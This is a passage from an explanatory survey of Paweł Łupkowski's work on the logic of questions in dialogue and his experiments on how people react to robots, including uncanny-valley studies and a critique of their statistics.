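Łupkowski relies on IEL to account for usefulness. His book *Logic of Questions in the Wild* (2016) starts from four issues about questions in conversation: what justifies raising a question, what a speaker reveals by asking it, what makes it relevant, and how it fits into a strategy. He argues that IEL can handle all four. He first applies erotetic implication and search scenarios to dialogues from language corpora, then builds formal dialogue systems on them, and finally turns to computers that answer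 their users cooperatively. This last idea, the basis of his Prolog procedure with Leszczyńska-Jasion, goes back to his *Cooperative Question-responses and Question Dependency* (2013).

Erotetic implication holds relative to background statements, which speakers rarely make explicit. "Does anybody want to buy an Amstrad?" implies "Are you giving it away?" only if we add the premise that somebody will want the computer exactly when it is free. This is a weakness in the analysis of real dialogues, because an analyst who chooses the premise after reading the reply can make almost any pair of questions fit.

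One might prefer a relation that needs no such help. *Compliance* comes from inquisitive semantics, a rival approach that treats a question as an issue to resolve and identifies it with the set of possibilities that would resolve it. Roughly, a second question complies with a first if

1. each answer to the second amounts to one of the answers to the first, or to several of them joined by "or", and
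2. each answer to the first settles the second.

In *Question dependency in terms of compliance and erotetic implication*, Łupkowski (2015) found compliance narrower and stricter than erotetic implication. The two relations differ even without background statements. In the example of the customer's order, "Has the customer paid and is the item in stock?" implies "Which of the two conditions hold?" But the second question does not comply with the first, whose only answers are "yes, both" and "no, not both". Its answer "paid, but not in stock" is more specific than "no, not both", so no combination of the first question's answers is equivalent to it.

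Compliance thus prevents a speaker from asking for more detail than the first question requires, which is a sensible rule for conversation. But a search needs the more detailed question as its middle step, so erotetic implication is better for planning one.

A working system also has to cope with sources that fail. The three-valued scenarios of Łupkowski and Leszczyńska-Jasion can also resolve the main question despite an unanswered sub-question when the conditions are alternatives. If an order can go by road or by rail, and nobody knows whether the road is open, a "yes" about the railway is enough to establish that the order can go.

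When a source fails, the questioner can also ask someone else. Łupkowski and Urbański's 2025 paper presents a dialogue system for this, DL(IEL)mult. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an extended version represents how both a group and its individual members divide up a question.

Tutorials need yet another arrangement, because a tutor may know the answer and still prefer to ask a question. Łupkowski built a dialogue system for tutorials in 2017 and applied it to the electronics tutorials, according to Urbański, van Lambalgen and Koszowy's (2017) introduction to the journal issue in which the system appeared.

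### Puzzles with fixed premises

Puzzles avoid the trouble with unstated premises, because whoever sets the puzzle also writes down what the solver knows. Łupkowski, Urbański and colleagues (2017), in *Erotetic Reasoning Corpus*, collected 402 solutions to such tasks, about 134,000 words, all in Polish. They come from three sources:

- The Erotetic Reasoning Test (270 solutions) presents a detective story and four questions. The solver picks the most useful question and explains the choice.
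- QuestGen (116) is an online game in which one player solves a mystery by putting yes-or-no questions to another, who has the missing facts.
- Mind Maze (16) is a card game with looser riddles, such as how a man without a visa could visit eight countries in one day. The conversations run to as many as 3,367 words.

Five volunteers trained in the logic of questions annotated the texts in three layers. One layer marks the structure of the task, another marks events such as long pauses and wrong information, and a third records whether the solver's reasoning meets the conditions of erotetic implication. In a check on 100 passages, agreement among two further annotators and the original annotation had a kappa of 0.8. The disagreements concerned the tags for the soundness and usefulness conditions, which matter most for the logic.

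In one story in the test, an engineer dealing with a bomb in a palace must cut either the green wire or the red one. Green is right if Steve planted the bomb, and red is right if, and only if, John did. If the day of the month was not even, Steve did it. The culprit is Steve, John or someone else. The solver may ask whether the day was even, whether Steve did it, whether John did it, or whether someone else did.

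Only the question about John works with either reply, because "yes" means red and "no" means green. One participant explained that a "yes" would mean green, while a "no" would leave only red and show that John was guilty. That reasoning fits the question about Steve, and it overlooks the possibility that it was someone else. A mistake like this is easier to identify when the premises are fixed than in a recorded conversation.

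Of 268 solutions in the test, 190 were correct, and in 149 of these the explanation met both conditions of erotetic implication. Solvers were instructed to choose a question that would settle the matter whether the answer was "yes" or "no", which is the usefulness condition in plain words. The test therefore measures how well people apply IEL's standard when they are given it, and does not show that they would adopt it on their own.

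Attempts to model real reasoning have also changed the logic. They led to *weak erotetic implication*, which requires only that at least one answer to the second question be useful. This allows the clerk with the order to ask about payment straight away. But in the palace case, all four questions about the bomb have at least one reply that identifies the wire, so all four meet the weaker condition, and the relation no longer separates the right choice from the wrong ones.

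QuestGen is a fairer test of what people do unprompted, because the players make up their own questions. Each story has a search scenario behind it. In one, a detective has to find out which of four cities a villain went to (Paris, London, Kiev or Moscow), and can do so by asking whether he left in the morning and whether he took the train. Players solved 91 of the 116 games, but only 44 of those solutions followed the scenario exactly. The other 47 do not count against IEL, since a norm can be sound even if people succeed without it. The players in those games may still have reasoned as IEL prescribes, because a main question can have several valid scenarios and the annotators compared each game only with the one its designers had in mind.

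## Experiments on how people react to robots

Since 2017, Łupkowski has published experiments on robots, mostly about their appearance, which cannot influence the judge in a Turing test because the machine is hidden. Many of the experiments concern the *uncanny valley*, the hypothesis that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, but like them less when they look almost, but not quite, human.

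### The hypothesis and why it is hard to test

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley hypothesis in 1970. He suggested that people like robots, dolls and puppets more as they come to resemble humans, but that liking drops sharply into a "valley" just short of full resemblance, then rises again for figures that look like real humans. One of his examples was an artificial hand, which may seem especially eerie to someone who shakes it believing it is alive and then notices the mistake. Mori also expected movement to make the effect stronger.

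Mori did no experiments on the uncanny valley, and few researchers tested the idea until the mid-2000s. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) found the evidence inconsistent.

In *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, a doctoral thesis that Łupkowski supervised, Ratajczyk (2025) explains that one difficulty is deciding what to measure. Mori's word for the reaction, *shinwakan*, has no direct English equivalent, and researchers have measured warmth, eeriness, likability or comfort in its place. These may not change together, since a character can be both strange and pleasant. Humanlikeness is just as hard to measure, because a robot can resemble a person in its face, in its behaviour or in what it seems able to feel.

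A study can miss the uncanny valley if none of its figures falls in that part of the humanlikeness scale. It can also find a false valley, because robots differ in many ways besides humanlikeness, and in a small set a single badly made face can produce a dip.

Nor do researchers agree on the cause. The main proposals are these:

- People cannot decide whether the figure is a human or a machine.
- Its features clash, as when realistic skin surrounds artificial eyes.
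- The arrangement of its features departs from that of a normal face.
- It seems to have feelings, which people do not expect of a machine. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued for this in 2012.

### Rating computer-generated figures

Łupkowski first examined the humanlikeness scale. *Human-likeness assessment for the Uncanny Valley Hypothesis* (Łupkowski, Rybka and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies with computer-generated characters. Participants judged how human each character looked in the first study and picked the most typical example of a category in the second. The team concluded that the way people make such judgements needs separate study. The two studies help prepare for a test of the hypothesis but do not test it, because judgements of how human a figure looks do not show how people feel about it.

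The same four researchers, Łupkowski, Marek Rybka, Dagmara Dziedzic and Wojciech Włodarczyk, then tested whether a figure's surroundings affect how people react to it. In an experiment published in 2019, one group saw 12 figures in an empty room, and another saw the same figures in suitable settings, such as a town or science-fiction scenery. Participants rated the figures' humanlikeness, their own comfort and their emotional reaction. The background made a significant difference to comfort for only one of the 12 figures, and to emotional reactions for only one. Either difference may be due to chance, because 12 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold have about a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive.

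Ratings also depend on what people are willing and able to report, so in another 2019 study Łupkowski, Dawid Ratajczyk and Marcin Jukiewicz compared the emotions participants reported with their bodily reactions. Bodily measures don't require people to find the right word for a feeling, but a faster pulse or sweatier skin indicates only arousal, which can come from interest as well as fear.

A third study from that year, *Attitude Towards Humanoid Robots and the Uncanny Valley Hypothesis* (Łupkowski and Gierszewska, 2019), looked for differences between people. Participants viewed 12 computer-generated humanoids, but standard questionnaires on attitudes to robots did not predict the uncanny valley. Two of the scales did correlate with the stress participants expected to feel when dealing with a robot. One measured unease about robots with human traits, such as emotions, and the other measured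 belief in human uniqueness. A questionnaire about robots in general may predict what people expect of robots better than how they react to a particular picture.

Results are hard to compare across laboratories when each one makes its own figures. *Towards the standardised set of stimuli for the uncanny valley phenomenon studies* (Łupkowski and Ratajczyk, 2023) provides a free set of 12 still figures, with guidelines based on combined data from earlier laboratory and online studies. A shared set makes experiments easier to repeat, but any peculiarity of the 12 figures will carry over into every study that uses them.

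### Belief in human uniqueness

*Belief in human nature uniqueness* is the conviction that some qualities belong to humans alone and that no robot, however advanced, could have them. The questionnaire measuring it has six statements, including that a robot will never have consciousness, never have morality, and never use language as a human does. People rate each from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree), so totals run from 6 to 42.

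Łupkowski and Jański-Mały (2020), in *The More You See Me the More You Like Me*, relate this belief to two objections to thinking machines that Turing discussed in 1950: that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave only to humans, and that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better hope they are impossible. A high score does not show why someone holds the belief. A person who does not dislike robots may still agree that they will never be conscious because of a considered theory of consciousness.

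Łupkowski and Filip Jański-Mały tested whether a short film could improve people's attitudes to robots. They measured attitudes with six more statements, on topics such as feeling nervous in front of a robot or worrying about its influence on children. Totals again run from 6 to 42, and a higher score means a more negative attitude.

Sixty-six people aged 17 to 45, half of them cognitive science students, filled in both questionnaires online. At least two weeks later, 50 of them watched a film and answered the attitude questions again. Twenty-eight watched a one-minute film of Boston Dynamics' robot Atlas crossing rough ground. The other 22 watched a slightly longer film of Honda's robot Asimo singing and dancing.

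Łupkowski and Jański-Mały report that the average attitude score fell from 29.54 to 19.90, which they call their most important finding. But the first figure cannot be right, because fifty people averaging 29.54 would have a total of 1,477 points. They also give the average first-round attitude score of all 66 people as 17.83, a total of only about 1,177 points.

The most likely explanation is that the two questionnaires were mixed up in the analysis. The average belief score was 29.09, very close to the supposed attitude score of 29.54. The averages given for the two film groups also fit the overall figures only if the names of the scales are swapped. The reported correlation between belief and attitude rises from 0.36 in the first round to 0.85 in the second, which would be unsurprising if the same people had answered the same questionnaire twice.

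If that is what happened, the study compared belief before the film with attitude after it. The score after the film, 19.90, is slightly worse than the first-round average of 17.83, so the films may not have improved attitudes. Separately, as Łupkowski and Jański-Mały acknowledge, no group answered the questions twice without seeing a film, so even a real change could have come from repeating the questionnaire.

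The first-round correlation of 0.36 is more credible and agrees with earlier research. People who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were somewhat more negative about dealing with robots. Women were also more negative than men, with averages of 19.15 and 15.81, though this difference only just reached significance (p = 0.0495).

The reported gap in belief is much larger, with women scoring 31.32 and men 15.81. But the men's figure is identical to their attitude score, and the overall average implies that it should be about 25.7, which would make the gap about a third as wide. The choice of film made no significant difference. The average attitude score was 22.27 after Atlas and 18.36 after Asimo (p = 0.09).

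### Four visitors to a virtual café

Belief in human uniqueness had not predicted the uncanny valley in the study with Gierszewska. Ratajczyk, Jakub Dakowski and Łupkowski also included this belief in an experiment published online in 2023 and in a journal issue in 2024. The article is part of Ratajczyk's thesis. Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) funded the project. NCN's project summary, *The uncanny valley in virtual reality*, names two suspected causes in its full title: uncertainty about a figure's category and the mind that people attribute to it.

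The 94 participants, 74 of them women, had an average age of 20.5. Most were students of psychology or cognitive science. Half wore a virtual reality headset and half used an ordinary screen. All watched a café scene in which four male or sexless characters came in one at a time, in random order, waved, waited and left. Participants rated how human each one looked on a scale of 1 to 5. They also rated how frightening, repulsive, strange and disturbing it was, and the sum of these four ratings was its eeriness score.

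The headset made no significant difference to either rating. Headset users felt more absorbed in the task, but those who felt more absorbed did not find the characters eerier. Twenty-two participants said they already knew of the uncanny valley, and their eeriness ratings did not differ significantly from those of the 64 who did not.

Participants rated the two robots eerier than the two humanlike figures, and they rated Ybot, a robot with a human shape but no facial expressions, the eeriest. They also filled in the belief questionnaire. The table lists the characters from least to most humanlike and shows how participants' questionnaire scores correlated with their eeriness ratings.

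| Character | Correlation between belief and eeriness | p |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.12 | 0.327 |
| Ybot | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| AJ | −0.16 | 0.225 |
| Brian | 0.01 | 0.938 |

People who believed more strongly in human uniqueness tended to find Ybot eerier, but the link was not significant for the other three. Ratajczyk and the other two researchers suggest that the uncanny valley may have less to do with difficulty telling what a figure is than with the standing of humans as a group. On this view, a robot close to the boundary between human and nonhuman threatens humans' special status, and people who care most about that status react most strongly.

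They also conclude that if a study recruits people with weak beliefs in human uniqueness, the uncanny valley may become too flat to detect. Students, the usual participants, are among the less religious groups, and more religious people tend to believe more strongly in human uniqueness. This could explain some of the conflicting results in the field.

The correlation is modest, however, and does not establish a cause, as the three researchers say. Participants answered the belief questions after meeting the characters, so an unpleasant encounter could have affected their answers. It is also unclear whether the belief matters only for Ybot. A significant correlation for one robot and a non-significant one for another do not show that the two correlations differ, and the article does not test the difference directly.

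It is also unclear whether Ybot belongs in Mori's valley. In a later experiment, participants rated what appears to be the same robot an average of 2.4 out of 5 for humanlikeness. A 3 on that scale means a figure is starting to look human, whereas Mori placed the valley just short of full human resemblance. Some researchers now propose a separate valley for moderately humanlike robots. But Ybot was the only figure of its kind in the café, so its blank face could explain the result equally well. The three researchers mention that people may have found its intentions hard to read.

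In a study published in 2022, Ratajczyk obtained a different curve from 224,544 YouTube comments on videos of 33 real robots. The more humanlike a robot was overall, the more negative the comments were and the more often they contained words such as "creepy". A valley-shaped pattern appeared only for facial features. In the café, by contrast, the most humanlike characters were the least eerie. The two results are compatible because the café's humanlike characters were animated people, while no existing robot can pass for a human at close range. The comments may therefore cover only the part of the curve that falls into the valley.

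### Appearance and the mind behind it

The last experiment in the thesis used the café again to separate a character's appearance from what people believe is controlling it. Ratajczyk, Monika Żyła, Piotr Jaworski and Łupkowski analysed data from 116 people, and the *International Journal of Social Robotics* accepted the article in October 2025.

Each participant wore a headset and played Twenty Questions with one character, which looked like either a robot or a human. The experimenters falsely told the participant that the character was either an artificial intelligence able to recognise emotions or another participant in a different room. A hidden experimenter chose each reply from 46 lines, which an actor had recorded in a flat voice so that they could pass for human or machine speech. The character always guessed the participant's word, "ladybug", after 14 questions.

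Participants found the robot eerier than the human figure, but the effect was small and barely significant (p = 0.049). Their beliefs about the mind behind the character did not significantly affect how eerie they found it. An earlier virtual reality study by Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler (2017) had found that characters seemed eerier when people thought a computer controlled them. The Poznań experiment had about 29 people in each of its four groups, so it could easily have missed a small effect and does not refute the earlier finding. It does count against the idea that a machine with apparent feelings is always unsettling.

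Participants tended to like the character more as a robot when they thought it was an AI, and more as a human figure when they thought it was a person. Its behaviour also seemed more realistic in these cases, which may be why participants liked it more. But when the researchers compared the four groups in pairs, they found no significant differences. They also excluded five people who had not believed they were talking to a person, all from the groups that had been told they were.

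Participants' bodily responses did not match their eeriness ratings. Their skin reacted more strongly when the human figure spoke, although they found the robot eerier. Their hearts beat faster when they thought they were playing against a person, whatever the character looked like. Ratajczyk interprets the skin response as a sign of engagement, which would make it a poor substitute for asking people whether a figure is eerie. The evidence for the skin response is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis appears to treat about 610 reactions from 112 people as if each came from a different person.

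The group has also studied attitudes to robots beyond the uncanny valley. In a 2021 review in Polish, Aleksandra Wasielewska and Łupkowski divided the influences on these attitudes into characteristics of the person (such as age, culture and religiousness), characteristics of the robot (such as its look and purpose), and factors that come from contact between the two. Łupkowski also supervised Wasielewska's later doctoral thesis on measuring such attitudes, *Perspektywa człowieka w interakcjach z robotami społecznymi* (2025), which includes a detailed review of the research.

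For 2026, the research plan of the Wydział Psychologii i Kognitywistyki UAM adds methods from linguistics and qualitative analysis to Łupkowski's project on artificial agents. These methods could fill a gap in the film study, where he and Jański-Mały regretted not asking participants to explain their answers.

### Robot ethics

Łupkowski has also approached robots through a board game, THREE, which is themed on the Three Laws of Robotics that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in 1942. Under them, a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. This ranking settles many conflicts between the laws, but not conflicts within a single law. For example, if a robot can save only one of two people, it breaks the first law whichever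 one it saves.

THREE is a cooperative game. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the paper on THREE presents it as a way to explore ethical problems in interactions between humans and robots, analyses the dilemmas that players face, and includes an evaluation of the game.

Łupkowski also wrote about AI ethics in an early article for the Polish journal *Ethos*. Its title translates as "The role of ethics and anthropology in thinking about artificial intelligence". "Anthropology" here probably means the theory of what a human being is, its usual sense in Polish philosophy. The database page *Pawel Lupkowski* lists 17 papers from 2006 to 2024, none with a title about AI risk or governance, but the list is incomplete and omits the *Ethos* article.
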